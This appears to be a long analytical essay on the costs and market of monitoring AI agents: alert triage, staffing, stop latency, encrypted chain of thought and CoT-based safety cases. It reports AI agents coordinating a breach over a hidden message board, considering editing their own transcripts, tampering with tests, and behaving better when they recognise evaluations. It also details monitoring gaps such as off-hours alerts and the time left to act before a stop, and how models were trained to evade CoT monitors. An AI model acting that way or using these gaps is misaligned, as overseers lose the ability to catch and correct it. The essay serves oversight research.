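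OpenAI's internal monitors work asynchronously, so the agent carries on while they read, which keeps training fast. OpenAI also leaves a flagged attempt's reward unchanged, to avoid teaching the model to hide its misconduct. But asynchronous monitors may detect harm only after the agent has done it. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* reports that at both Anthropic and OpenAI, reviews of internal coding agents came after the session had ended. At OpenAI they arrived about 30 minutes later. By then, a colleague might already have merged the agent's code into the company's software.

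Stopping an agent takes time too. In November 2026 OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central service that can halt any model in its research systems. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* explains that the software running a model needs permission from Control Room before it returns an output. The software reuses each permission for a short time, so a model can keep generating for up to 35 seconds after a decision to stop its task. OpenAI says it is working to reduce this delay to zero.

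In the September incident, a responder was reviewing the alert within about 18 minutes after the model reached the internet. An agent in a similar case could have nearly 19 minutes to act, including Control Room's 35 seconds, plus however long the responder takes to decide. An agent that acts every five seconds could take more than 200 actions in 19 minutes.

If Control Room fails, it blocks all requests to the models it covers until engineers restore it, so that an attacker can't escape control by disabling it. An ordinary software fault could therefore stop research on OpenAI's most advanced models. OpenAI presumably prefers an occasional outage to another breach.

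### Storage and privacy

A monitor that reads a session afterwards needs a record of it. Srikumar and Nguyen give the example of a bank whose agents check new clients' identities and credit histories. They argue that storing and processing every model call, reasoning step and tool call would be impractical for the bank.

Storing the text is cheap. At $10 per million tokens, a $1 session contains about 100,000 tokens, or 400 kilobytes. A million sessions fill 400 gigabytes, which costs about $8 a month to store at a typical price of $0.02 per gigabyte. Screenshots and large files would raise the storage cost, but the main expense is having a model or a person read the logs. Gathering the logs can also be difficult, because the bank, the AI company and the makers of the agent's tools may each hold part of the record.

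Activations are far larger than text. If each layer produces 10,000 two-byte numbers per token, one layer's activations for the million sessions fill two million gigabytes. Storing them would cost $40,000 a month. Storing every layer of a 100-layer model would cost $4 million a month, four times as much as running the sessions. A developer will therefore normally run its probes during the session and keep only the scores. To try a new probe on old sessions, it has to run the saved text through the model again.

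Srikumar and Nguyen suggest that companies log less, citing network security, where engineers may record one packet of data in every 1,000. That works well for measuring traffic or noticing an attack that involves millions of packets, but if the misconduct were a single edit to one file, the log would miss it 999 times out of 1,000. Keeping whole sessions and reviewing a sample of them, as OpenAI does, avoids this problem at little extra storage cost.

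Privacy also limits what companies can record. Agents handle medical files, contracts and passwords, and a full log copies all of these into another database that someone could steal or misuse. Srikumar and Nguyen want logs to be designed from the start with rules on what companies record, who can read it and how long they keep it. Deleting records early protects customers but makes it harder to notice a pattern that develops over months.

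OpenAI monitors customers less closely than its own staff. Diario TI reports that it honours some customers' contracts not to retain any of their data, even though this can leave the monitor with less context. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI doesn't routinely send flagged customer sessions to its human reviewers. Where the software allows it, the system pauses the conversation and gives the user information to review, and business customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams. This protects customers' data and saves OpenAI the cost of reviewing it, but customers then need their own staff or a monitoring company to deal with the alerts.

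### When most alerts are false

Reviewers spend a larger share of their time on false alarms when misconduct is rarer. If 100 of a million sessions involve misconduct, a monitor that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest produces 90 true alerts and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than one alert in 100 is real.

Reviewing the 10,089 alerts at ten minutes each would take about 1,680 hours. A company that runs a million sessions a week would need 42 full-time reviewers, who would spend nearly all their time on false alarms. For half of the alerts to be real, the company would have to reduce the false positive rate from 1% to about 0.009%.

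An investigating agent can do much of this work. Suppose it dismisses 99% of the false alarms and passes on 90% of the real alerts. People then receive 181 alerts, of which 81 are real, and need about 30 hours to read them. At $5 per investigation and $100 per hour of human time, the total cost is about $53,000, compared with $168,000 if people read everything. However, the agent also dismisses nine of the 90 real alerts.

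Reviewing alerts for long periods also wears people down. According to Srikumar and Nguyen, 71% of staff in security operations centres, where analysts watch for intrusions into a company's network, report burnout. These analysts face thousands of alerts a day and routinely miss important ones. The bank's reviewers would also need enough expertise to tell a defensible decision about a client from a discriminatory one, so the bank couldn't simply hire more junior staff to sort alerts.

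Help Net Security describes similar pressures at AI companies, drawing on an analysis by researchers at the University of Oxford and the non-profit SaferAI. A company may remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything, or keep its review requirements the same while agents write more and more code. Each decision can be sensible by itself. But a rule against something that happens once in a million sessions will usually have caught nothing so far, so its record is little help in deciding whether to keep it.

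Reviewers can save time by reading the agent's explanation of what it did, but this makes their judgement less independent. If the billing agent describes its edit as a correction to an outdated test, a hurried reviewer may accept that without recalculating the invoice. A company that measures reviewers by how many alerts they close discourages this slower check.

### Keeping someone on duty

A week has 168 hours, so keeping one seat staffed at all times takes 168 / 40, or 4.2 people on 40-hour weeks. If each of them is away for six weeks a year on holiday, training or sick leave, the number rises to about 4.7. A second seat doubles the number of staff. An on-call rota, in which the system wakes people when necessary, needs fewer staff, but only if false alarms are rare enough to let them sleep.

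Diario TI reports that false alarms prevent OpenAI from keeping alerts active around the clock for every kind of work. Only alerts from the training of its most advanced models can reach staff at any hour. Alerts from other traffic reach people only during working hours, and alerts from internal Codex use are switched off. When alerts are on, the most urgent ones usually reach the security and training teams within 15 minutes.

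A 40-hour working week covers about 24% of the week. An urgent alert raised just after 5 p.m. on Friday could wait 64 hours, until 9 a.m. on Monday. In OpenAI's replay of the Hugging Face incident, the monitors gave a little over 30 hours' warning before the breach. That incident began in an evaluation, and staff appear to receive alerts about that sort of work only in working hours. If the same warning had come on a Friday evening, they might not have seen it until after the breach.

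Automatic pauses offer a way around this. Some critical alerts can already pause the affected work, according to NDTV Profit, and OpenAI is developing a safeguard that would pause it whenever nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes. This would protect against an agent that misbehaves at night, but every false alarm at night would also stop the work until someone arrived.

Whether a night shift is cheaper than an automatic pause depends on what the pause would interrupt. A training run on 10,000 chips at $2 per chip per hour costs $20,000 an hour, so an eight-hour pause wastes $160,000 if nobody else can use the chips. Staffing one seat around the clock with 4.2 people at $200,000 a year each costs about $16,000 a week, so one pause caused by a false alarm would cost as much as about ten weeks of cover. For a small evaluation on 20 chips, the same pause would waste only $320, and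 the company would do better to let it stop. At these prices, it makes sense to reserve round-the-clock cover for the largest training runs, provided that other work pauses automatically.

Real incidents can interrupt work for much longer. The Tribune reports that OpenAI paused the training of its most advanced models for 11 days while it strengthened its security, and resumed on 1 October. That is 3% of a year's training time. The loss came from faults in containment that existed regardless of the monitors, but a company that monitors well will find more reasons to stop.

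### What is known about the reviewers

OpenAI and Anthropic have published little about how many alerts people read. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports that an earlier version of OpenAI's system, which the company described in March 2026, used GPT-5.4 Thinking to review internal coding sessions after they ended and sent suspicious ones to people. According to the website LLMBase, about 1,000 conversations led to moderate-severity alerts that needed human review, and none reached the highest level. Many of these conversations came from deliberate tests. Two existing teams, Safety Oversight and Security Incident Response, investigated the alerts.

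Reviewing 1,000 alerts at ten minutes each would take one person about four weeks. That is a small workload over several months for a company of OpenAI's size, though some cases would certainly take longer. The expanded system covers many more kinds of work and probably produces more alerts.

Help Net Security reports that people at Anthropic read roughly 30 summaries a week from the system that monitors internal coding agents. Even at half an hour each, this would take 15 hours, less than half of one person's working week. The number could be small because the automated layers are good at dismissing false alarms, or because Anthropic set them to pass on only as much as its staff could read. The company could find out which by planting simulated attacks in the traffic, and publish how many reach a human reviewer.

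None of these accounts gives the number of reviewers or responders at either company, or how many work on monitoring full-time. In August 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had "shifted a lot of compute" to alignment research and to its new monitoring systems, as quoted by thezvi. He didn't say how much compute or mention staff.

The clearest staffing figure is for outside evaluators. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four independent organisations to examine its safeguards from inside the company. One of them, Apollo Research, is sending six people for four months, according to thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. That is two years of one person's work, partly to establish whether OpenAI would detect a model working against it. The figure excludes the time OpenAI employees spend answering the team's questions and preparing its access.

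A company also needs to decide who can act on an alert. The Oxford and SaferAI researchers found that the companies' published safety frameworks name nobody with the power to pause or restrict a model. Someone may hold that power without the public knowing. If no one does, a responder could read an alert within three minutes and then spend an hour looking for a manager who can authorise a shutdown.

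### New models, new monitors

Developers have to redo part of the monitoring work for every new model. Help Net Security points out that when a company deploys a new model, the monitor keeps applying rules based on the old model's behaviour until someone updates them. This gap is worst when employees get a model before testers have finished with it, because the company then knows least about what the model might do.

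Besides refitting the probes, engineers must reset the monitors' alert thresholds. If the new model's normal behaviour pushed the false positive rate in the earlier example from 1% to 2%, there would be another 10,000 false alarms per million sessions. OpenAI's experience with instructions tuned for Sol suggests that replacing the reviewer with a better model also means rewriting its instructions.

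Researchers also have to replace tests that newer models recognise as artificial. During training, the monitored model changes even faster, and the monitors have to keep working as it does. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes tracking how often monitors flag misconduct from one RL step to the next, to help decide whether to continue a run or change it.

Updating the monitors costs about the same whether the model handles a thousand sessions or a billion. If five engineers at $200,000 a year each spend two months on the work, it costs about $167,000. Over a million sessions, that is almost 17 cents each, about 15 times the $0.01135 that the layered system costs to run. Over a billion sessions, it is less than a fiftieth of a cent each. The expense therefore hardly matters to a large developer, but it may be a small developer's main monitoring cost, and it recurs with every release.

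## How model design shapes the market for monitoring tools

A company that can't afford to rebuild its monitors for every release could buy them from a vendor, which spreads the work over many customers. The evidence a vendor receives limits what it can sell. A record of an agent's actions is enough for logging and policy checks, but reviewing the agent's reasoning requires its chain of thought (CoT), and running probes requires its activations.

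### What each kind of access makes possible

Suppose the billing company rents its coding agent from an AI developer. The agent's tool calls run on the company's systems, so the company has a record of every command and can give it to any vendor. The vendor can store and search the record, or enforce a rule that no agent may change an expected test result without approval. These tools work equally well whether the model reasons in hidden states or writes its reasoning down. But the record doesn't show why the agent changed an expected result, so the vendor has to send honest corrections to a reviewer along with dishonest ones.

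A monitoring vendor with access to a model's chain of thought could have a language model search it for the reason the model acted as it did. If the model is closed, meaning the developer keeps the weights private, only the developer can release the chain of thought.

Probes also have to run near the hardware that runs the model. If one layer produces 10,000 two-byte activations per token, a model writing 50 tokens a second produces a megabyte a second from that layer alone. Ten thousand simultaneous sessions would produce ten gigabytes a second. Sending all that to another company would be expensive, so a probe vendor needs whoever runs the model to install its software.

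| Evidence | Who controls it | What a vendor can sell |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | The customer, when the tools run on its systems | Logging, search, policy checks |
| CoT | The developer for closed models, the operator for open ones | Review of the agent's reasoning |
| Activations | Whoever runs the weights | Probes |

### What customers can read

Customers' software reaches a commercial model through an application programming interface (API). When OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024, its API hid their reasoning tokens (Willison, 2024, *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*). Anthropic was more open at first. Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, according to Anthropic's 2025 developer guide, *Extended thinking*. For the Claude 4 models, customers got a summary and had to contact the sales team for the full text.

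Anthropic has since become more restrictive. As of November 2026, no display setting returns the raw CoT, according to Anthropic's *Thinking*, and most of the newer Claude models return no reasoning text unless the customer asks for a summary. Google's Gemini models also return only the final output by default, though customers can request summaries, according to *Gemini thinking*. OpenAI gives users of its hosted models only summaries of the reasoning, according to *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*.

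| Models | Reasoning text a customer can read | Raw CoT |
|---|---|---|
| Newer Claude models | None by default, a summary on request | Encrypted |
| Gemini 2.5 and 3 series | None by default, a summary on request | Encrypted |
| OpenAI's hosted models | A summary on request | Encrypted |
| OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss | All of it, unless the customer excludes it | Readable |

The encrypted copies exist because a model needs its earlier reasoning to continue a task, and the customer's software often stores the conversation between requests. *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026), a cryptographer's account, describes how the API sends the application an encrypted block that the application can return but not read. When the block is returned, the developer's server decrypts it and gives the model its reasoning back. The billing company could therefore have the agent's whole CoT on its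 own disk and be unable to read it.

McCanna, a blogger, inspected the session logs that Anthropic's coding agent had saved on his machine. He expected to find the model's reasoning but found only a 600-character signature. He warns companies to consider this before they promise anyone an audit trail. He also notes that getting the full reasoning requires an enterprise agreement, so some large customers may have access beyond what the public documentation describes.

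### What a summary is worth to a monitor

A vendor could review the summaries instead. Anthropic has a different model write them and says they preserve the key ideas of the reasoning. But a summary that is good for the customer could leave out details that matter for monitoring, such as the billing agent's one sentence about taking a shortcut. Developers could measure this loss by giving the same monitor raw CoTs and summaries from the same runs, then publishing its error rates for both.

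Summaries are also an unreliable basis for a product because they sometimes go missing. In *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, a user called JD42 reported on OpenAI's forum that one type of summary had started coming back empty. In *Missing Gemini thought summaries*, a developer described the same problem with requests to Gemini 3 Pro Preview that had previously worked. In *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, a respondent on OpenAI's forum explained that o3 sometimes left out summaries, particularly when the request included tools, which is a problem for monitoring because agents use tools. The respondent added that customers had to verify their organisation with OpenAI to receive summaries. These individual complaints don't show how often summaries fail, but a vendor can't fix such a fault itself.

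Customers do get some weaker evidence. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* explains that each response includes the number of tokens the model used for reasoning, even if the customer sees none of them. A monitor could flag a one-line edit that took 3,000 tokens of reasoning, but the count wouldn't show whether the model had considered cheating or struggled with a difficult bug. Some Claude models also write short progress updates between tool calls, such as "Corrected the expected total". The model writes these for the person watching and can skip them, so they are closer to the agent's closing message than to its private reasoning.

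Customers pay for the full reasoning whether or not they can read it. In the earlier price example, a company that chose GPT-6.2 Sol over Astra for its monitorability would pay four cents more per task for reasoning that only OpenAI could read in full. OpenAI's monitors might then protect the company better, but the company's own monitors would gain little.

### Why developers hide the reasoning

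Anthropic's main stated reason is distillation, which means training one model on another's output to copy its abilities. A CoT is especially useful for this because it contains the steps as well as the answer. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes campaigns that use thousands of fake accounts to collect reasoning, and warns that a copied model can acquire dangerous abilities without the original's safeguards.

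Even when the reasoning was encrypted, a user could get Claude to decrypt a block and print its reasoning by editing the conversation before it. For several recent models, the API therefore checks that the earlier messages, tools and instructions are unchanged. If they have changed, the request fails unless the customer has chosen to drop the affected reasoning. The check applies to every account for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and to accounts created since 31 August 2026 for four other models.

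OpenAI cites safety as its reason for showing only summaries of the CoT, and hiding the raw text can help protect monitorability. If customers saw every rude remark or false start, the company would have a commercial reason to train the CoT to look presentable. Keeping the CoT private removes some of that pressure, but it also prevents customers and independent vendors from using the raw text.

The defences against copying also affect legitimate monitoring tools. If a security product finds a malicious instruction from a web page in the billing agent's conversation and deletes it from an earlier message, the API may reject the next request. The customer can drop the affected reasoning instead, but Anthropic warns that this can significantly increase the number of output tokens. For common edits, such as summarising old messages to save space, Anthropic offers its own replacements, which moves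 work that outside software used to do onto the developer's platform.

On four recent Claude models, only the account that created an encrypted reasoning block, or an account linked to it, can use the block. If an unlinked vendor receives the logs and sends the session back to Claude for review, the API drops the reasoning, so the vendor can't use Claude to review it. This restriction protects private information in leaked transcripts and makes stolen transcripts less useful for distillation.

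Even within one account, a customer can't freely choose which Claude model reviews another's reasoning. Monitoring is cheapest when a small model checks a large one, but Anthropic restricts transfers of reasoning from more advanced models to less capable ones with weaker safeguards. As a result, Claude Haiku 5.5 can't read encrypted reasoning from Opus 5.5 or any of the Fable models, though Opus 5.5 can read Haiku 5.5's. The customer could continue an Opus session with Fable 5.2, which can read Opus 5.5's reasoning on some platforms, and ask it to assess the work. But Fable may refuse a request that tries to draw out the internal reasoning.

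Developers have options between full publication and complete secrecy. A developer could keep the CoT in-house by running a vendor's monitor on its own servers and returning only alerts. The vendor would have to trust the developer to run the monitor faithfully, and the developer would have to make sure that the alerts didn't reveal the reasoning piece by piece.

### What open-weight models change

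OpenAI handles the chain of thought differently for its open models than for its hosted ones. In *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, it asks companies that host gpt-oss to return the raw chain of thought unless the customer excludes it. Hiding the reasoning wouldn't prevent distillation, since anyone can download the weights and generate as much reasoning as they like.

If the billing company ran its agent on gpt-oss, it could give a vendor the actions and the chain of thought (CoT), and let the vendor install probes. It could also keep the actions, CoT and probes on its own machines, which matters to banks and hospitals that can't send records elsewhere. The vendor wouldn't need OpenAI's permission, and could advertise its error rates on a model that customers can test themselves.

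In return, the company would have to run the model or pay a host, and might have to accept weaker performance than the best closed model offers. It would also take over the safety work that a developer does for a hosted service. The developer of an open model can't watch how everyone uses it or recall the weights after finding a fault. A user who wants to misuse the model can leave the monitor out. Open weights therefore help vendors whose customers want monitoring, but do little to help a government monitor unwilling users.

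### Which monitors survive a change of model

When the billing company changes models, its rule about editing tests needs little work, because it detects edits to the test files even if the new agent makes them with different commands. A text monitor can carry over too, as long as the new model's reasoning is available and resembles the old model's. Moving from gpt-oss to a hosted model would break the monitor, because the customer would lose the raw CoT. Even a move between two open models may require new instructions and thresholds, as OpenAI found when it tuned its monitoring instructions for GPT-5.6 Sol.

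Probes transfer worst between models, because each one reads a pattern in a single model's activations. A vendor that supports 20 models and looks for ten kinds of misconduct may need 200 probes. Each new model requires ten more, and new examples to test them on. A text monitor could start from ten sets of instructions, one for each kind of misconduct.

The cost of probes per customer depends on how many customers use the same weights. If fitting and checking ten probes costs $50,000 and 1,000 companies run the same open model, the cost is $50 per company. If one company fine-tunes its own version and the old probes stop working, it may have to pay the full $50,000. Popular open models are therefore better business for a probe vendor than customised ones.

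A log of an agent's actions is the most portable evidence, but it is the least useful for understanding why the agent did something. Richer evidence ties buyers more closely to a particular model or provider. For example, a customer that relies on a developer's built-in probes would have to replace its monitoring along with its model, so it has a reason to stay even if a rival offers a better price.

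### Common log formats

Providers also put reasoning in different places. Anthropic's responses have one field for the summary and another for the encrypted reasoning. Google uses similar fields with partly different names. OpenAI had no official format for returning a raw CoT through its older Chat Completions interface, so it asked hosts of gpt-oss to adopt a convention from OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many companies' models.

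Software can hide some of these differences. Pydantic's library for building agents gives developers a common way to handle reasoning, but stores raw CoTs separately from summaries. A few lines of code can rename a field, but no converter can recover the text that a summary left out, so a common format helps vendors much less than common access to raw CoTs would.

Srikumar and Nguyen argue for a shared record of which model a company called, which tools the agent used and what data it accessed. This would help a vendor follow the billing agent across the AI company, the code repository and the payment system. They point out that network security had decades to develop shared tools and standards, and they expect coordination on agents to take time as well. So far, there are mostly conventions within particular products, plus proposals for something broader.

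A shared record also needs a way to identify the agent. If one log lists it as "billing-bot" and another lists only the employee who started it, a vendor may not realise that two suspicious actions came from the same agent. One proposal would give agents their own credentials by extending OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets people authorise software to act for them. That would help connect the logs, though persistent identifiers can also make it easier to trace an agent's activity to its user.

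### What NIST found

The proposal for agent credentials appears in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a survey by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It covers 87 papers and comments from three workshops in April and May 2025, which brought together more than 200 people from government, companies and universities.

Participants said there were few trusted standards or vetted tools. One asked whether third-party monitoring products were available and whether anyone had assessed them. Others wanted a software layer that would let the same security monitoring work across providers. But monitoring needs differ between uses, and one participant complained that every application calculated its metrics differently, which made it hard to build a common platform. A vendor can standardise records of file edits more easily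 than judgements about whether those edits were wrong.

Limited access was another recurring problem. Rao and colleagues list model reasoning, training data and model components among the properties that outsiders can't see well enough. They cite an experiment in which teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on having samples of the training data, and the team without them failed. Access to a model's chain of thought and activations may therefore not be enough to answer some questions.

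The survey also gives reasons to doubt that the need for monitoring tools will lead to sales. Participants mentioned the cost of monitoring, the difficulty of hiring experts and customers' lack of incentive to pay for an extra feature. Some of the most useful records contain trade secrets or personal data, so companies may be unwilling or legally unable to share them.

These findings describe what practitioners found difficult, not how common or expensive each problem is. The workshops took place in spring 2025, and some products have improved since. However, in July 2026 Srikumar and Nguyen described nearly the same gaps in infrastructure, so the main complaints still applied.

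### Who supplies monitoring

AI developers are the only suppliers of monitoring tools with routine access to all the evidence from their closed models, and they can pause a model when a monitor raises an alert. But a developer has a commercial interest in the results of monitoring its own product. At NIST's workshops, participants asked how anyone could trust internal compliance monitoring after so many compliance failures.

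Cloud companies have the next best position, though hosting a closed model doesn't automatically let them share its reasoning. *Extended thinking*, Amazon's guide to using Claude on AWS, told customers to contact their account team for the full output of Claude 4 models, much as Anthropic's own guide did. Cloud companies also hold records of network traffic, storage and user permissions. When they run open-weight models, they can offer probes without asking a rival for access.

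Security firms usually start with the customer's own systems. They already watch for stolen passwords and unusual data transfers, and an agent that sends invoices to an unknown address looks suspicious even if no one can read its reasoning. Independent vendors can specialise in tracing agents or reviewing their text, and can compare models from several developers. NIST describes a rapidly growing range of proprietary and open-source tools. If a cloud or security company buys an independent vendor, it can connect the vendor's product to its own records, but customers may worry that the product won't support rival platforms well.

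Outside evaluators examine a model for a few weeks or months, usually before release, and report what they find. One of NIST's participants described such evaluations as often "one-off events". An evaluation can establish whether the developer's monitors work, but someone else has to monitor the model afterwards.

These suppliers make the size of the market hard to define. NIST's six categories of monitoring cover functionality, operations, human interaction, security, compliance and large-scale effects. A forecast that counts tools for tracking response times and server failures will be much larger than one that counts only tools for detecting an agent's misconduct. A vendor's estimate is best treated as a sales claim unless the vendor states which products it counted and how it calculated their future revenue.

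### Demand from rules and audits

Regulation can create customers for monitoring tools. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to collect and analyse performance data after deployment, and to use it to manage risk. The lawyer Gauci (2026) notes in his commentary *Monitoring AI Systems In Production* that the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 also requires documented monitoring from organisations that want certification. He argues that regulators are asking for more than current methods can deliver, citing NIST's finding that validated methods are still lacking.

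If demand for monitoring tools grows before reliable methods exist, buyers could end up favoring the wrong products. A company can satisfy an auditor with a dashboard, a written procedure and a year of stored logs, even if its monitor would miss a doctored test. Standards could prevent this by requiring vendors to report detection and false positive rates on a shared set of test cases.

The same issue applies to state measures on audits, such as Illinois SB 315 and California AB 1405. An audit requirement creates work for auditors, but what they can do depends on what they may examine. With only documents and interviews, they can check whether a company follows its procedures. They need the raw chain of thought to test a reasoning monitor independently, and white-box access to test a probe.

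### The case for deeper outside access

Evaluators have the strongest reason to want access to a model's internals. *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026), which the evaluator Apollo Research wrote with the organisation AVERI, argues that tests based only on inputs and outputs are losing value because models can recognise them and behave better than they would in real use.

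Apollo tested this possibility with OpenAI's o3. When the researchers removed passages in which the model reasoned about being evaluated, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. In another comparison, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such passages. An ordinary customer couldn't run this experiment on a closed model, because it requires editing the chain of thought and letting the model continue from the altered text.

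Reading the CoT may not reveal every case in which a model suspects it is being evaluated. Anthropic examined Claude Mythos Preview using probes and a tool that describes activations in words. It found signs that the model recognised an evaluation in 6.5% of cases, although the model wrote this down in only 0.8%. The higher figure is inexact because these tools can misread activations, but an outsider with only the CoT could not have checked it.

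Apollo Research wants evaluators to receive, at minimum, the raw CoT, intermediate activations, permission to fine-tune the model, and versions with fewer safety restrictions. It also wants developers to give outside evaluators an equivalent of any other access they use in their own tests, unless they can show that the outside evaluators don't need it. For example, a developer that suppresses a model's internal signs of suspecting a test should let outside evaluators do the same. Under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, adequate access for in-house evaluators already includes the CoT and, where appropriate, activations. Apollo suggests that regulators extend this by clarifying what counts as state-of-the-art access, and that governments ask for such access when they buy AI for high-stakes uses.

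Apollo has a commercial interest in wider access, since it evaluates models for the leading developers. Wider access would also give more people a chance to leak or copy valuable reasoning. Apollo proposes isolated testing environments to reduce that risk, but leaves the technical details to future research. The argument for access is stronger for evaluators than for monitoring vendors in general, because a developer can supervise a few visitors in a secure room much more easily than it can release activations from millions of customer sessions.

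### Opposing predictions

People disagree about whether monitorable models would help or hurt outside vendors. Much of the disagreement turns on who receives the evidence:

| | Outsiders can use the evidence | Only the developer can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Readable reasoning | Vendors sell reasoning review across many models | Developers build it in, and vendors sell action logs and policy checks |
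| Opaque reasoning | Specialists sell probes and evaluations | Developers monitor alone, and vendors sell logs and containment |

Readable reasoning could enlarge the market because it makes monitors more accurate, and customers are more likely to pay for a tool that catches real problems. OpenAI's finding that monitors usually do better with the chain of thought (CoT) supports the claim about accuracy. Whether the market grows depends on who has access to the CoT. A more readable CoT helps any vendor if the model is open-weight, like gpt-oss, but mainly helps the developer's own monitor if the model is hosted.

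Buyers also have trouble rewarding developers for monitorability because they can't easily compare models on it. Davies and Bearman audited disclosures by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind against a set of indicators and found that no company published all of them. But each indicator appeared in at least one company's disclosures, so publishing them all looks feasible.

Readable reasoning could instead shrink the market by making monitoring cheap enough to include in the price of the model. An efficient built-in system can cost little; Anthropic's misuse classifiers add just under 1% to computing costs. A vendor would struggle to sell a generic version of the same service, but would have a better chance with checks specific to the customer's business, such as who may approve a refund or whether an invoice should total 12.50. A bank that uses models from three developers may also prefer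 one independent monitor to three built-in ones.

If reasoning becomes opaque, customers may need specialists who can read activations. Apollo's argument and the gap between Mythos Preview's written and unwritten test awareness both support this. Specialists can meet this demand only where they have white-box access. They would also have to adapt their tools to every model, which favours a few evaluators working under contract over a large market of ordinary products.

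Opacity could instead leave the developer as the only organisation able to monitor a model's reasoning. Current commercial terms make this outcome more likely for closed models. Developers already encrypt the chain of thought, and Anthropic has tightened its restrictions with successive models. These restrictions apply even to reasoning that is still written as text, so outsiders are losing access to models' reasoning faster than it is becoming unreadable.

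Action-based monitoring should have customers however models are designed. Srikumar and Nguyen report that the share of agents' tools that take direct action, such as editing files or making payments, rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Customers of opaque models might spend more on sandboxes and strict permissions instead, but those work best against failures someone has predicted.

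Comparing companies that run open-weight models with similar companies that use hosted ones could test whether access matters this much. If readable reasoning enlarges the market when outsiders can use it, vendors should sell more reasoning review and more probes to the companies running open models. If both groups buy mainly action logs, the obstacle is more likely to be cost, weak demand or the quality of the tools than developers' refusal to share.

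## Whether developers should accept the cost

A developer that keeps a hosted model's chain of thought (CoT) readable bears the whole monitorability tax but shares the benefits with others. Its engineers find faults sooner, and its customers and anyone an agent harms have a better chance of learning what happened. Keeping the CoT readable can therefore be worthwhile for everyone the developer's models affect, even if it loses the company money.

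### Finding faults

After the coding agent tampers with a test, the developer's engineer has to choose between rewriting a prompt, repairing a reward that accepts altered tests, and training the agent to read code better. A sentence in the CoT may show which fix is needed. Without it, the engineer may have to rerun the task many times under different conditions. OpenAI has said that following the CoT helped it correct alignment faults in earlier models, according to the news site Infobae.

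In the earlier pricing example, the more monitorable option cost an extra $200,000 over ten million tasks. If the CoT saves engineers an hour on each failure they investigate, and an hour costs $100, the savings cover the extra cost once they investigate 2,000 failures, or one for every 5,000 tasks. A company that investigates fewer failures needs another reason to pay for the more monitorable option.

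### Investigating incidents

Serious incidents are rarer, but the written record can matter more in them. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers the July breach of Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents coordinated over several days on an unsanctioned message board. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research investigated it with Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk of METR. According to Henry, they spent six days at OpenAI, and their evidence was the message board and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning.

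Greenblatt later wrote that a lack of CoT transcripts would have greatly hampered the investigation, according to Infobae (in Spanish). Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a Washington think tank, similarly said that reading the CoTs was one of the few ways to piece together what had happened (Kahn, 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*).

The investigators relied on the saved transcripts partly because they couldn't query the main model. OpenAI told METR that the model, a research version, was unavailable even to OpenAI's own researchers, so nobody could rerun it to test an explanation. The transcripts also contained motives that a log of commands would not have shown. For example, some agents had looked into editing their transcripts because they believed a scorer would read them.

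Greenblatt's remark is one investigator's judgement, and nobody has tried to reconstruct the incident without the transcripts. The agents had also altered parts of some of the transcripts. Still, the alternatives to the transcripts were poor. Henry searched 91 pages from METR and 51 from OpenAI for any mention of activations or interpretability and found none.

### Arguing that a model is safe to use

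In a safety case, a developer argues, with evidence, that its AI system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Schulz (2025), in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, explains that developers have mostly argued that their models couldn't cause a catastrophe even if they tried (an inability case). As models improve, developers need other arguments. They can argue that supervision would stop the model from doing harm (a control case) or that the model would reliably choose not to (a trustworthiness case).

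To make a control case based on the CoT, a developer first shows that the model can't carry out the dangerous act without written reasoning, and then shows that a monitor would catch that reasoning.

Suppose a model fails all 300 times that testers give it a chance to copy itself out of the company's servers without a CoT, and a monitor catches 90% of attempts that use one. The model's true success rate without a CoT could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. An attempt would then get through at most about 10% of the time, and a better monitor would reduce that. But if the next model succeeds in 30% of attempts without a CoT, improving the monitor no longer helps much. GPT-6 Astra's high no-CoT capability weakens safety cases in this way.

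The tests for both parts are demanding. When testers forbid a CoT, they still have to let the model write meaningless filler text, because the extra tokens can give it room to compute. Schulz recommends testing the monitor with a method from an earlier paper by Emmons and others. Testers explain the monitoring to the model, suggest ways to hide its reasoning, give it private space to plan, and finally train it against the monitor.

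With enough training, models in those experiments evaded the monitor completely, so the developer has to judge whether ordinary training put similar pressure on the model. Schulz calls that comparison an open problem. A model might also deliberately fail the tests. He argues that a control case requires the model to withstand every trick a prompt could teach it, because a widely used model will probably come across research papers describing them. A trustworthiness case is less demanding, since the monitor only has to work during pre-release testing, when the developer controls what the model reads.

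OpenAI already relies on monitorability when arguing that its models are safe enough to use. After GPT-6.2 Astra's release, Tomek Korbak, then one of the company's alignment researchers, wrote that CoT monitoring was central to its strategy for alignment failures and had no replacement. According to thezvi, monitors that saw both Astra's CoT and its actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape. That evidence doesn't cover everything the model might do. Astra is also the first public model that OpenAI has rated "High" for AI self-improvement capability, so the company's safety argument has to support more than it did for earlier models.

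### Holding someone responsible

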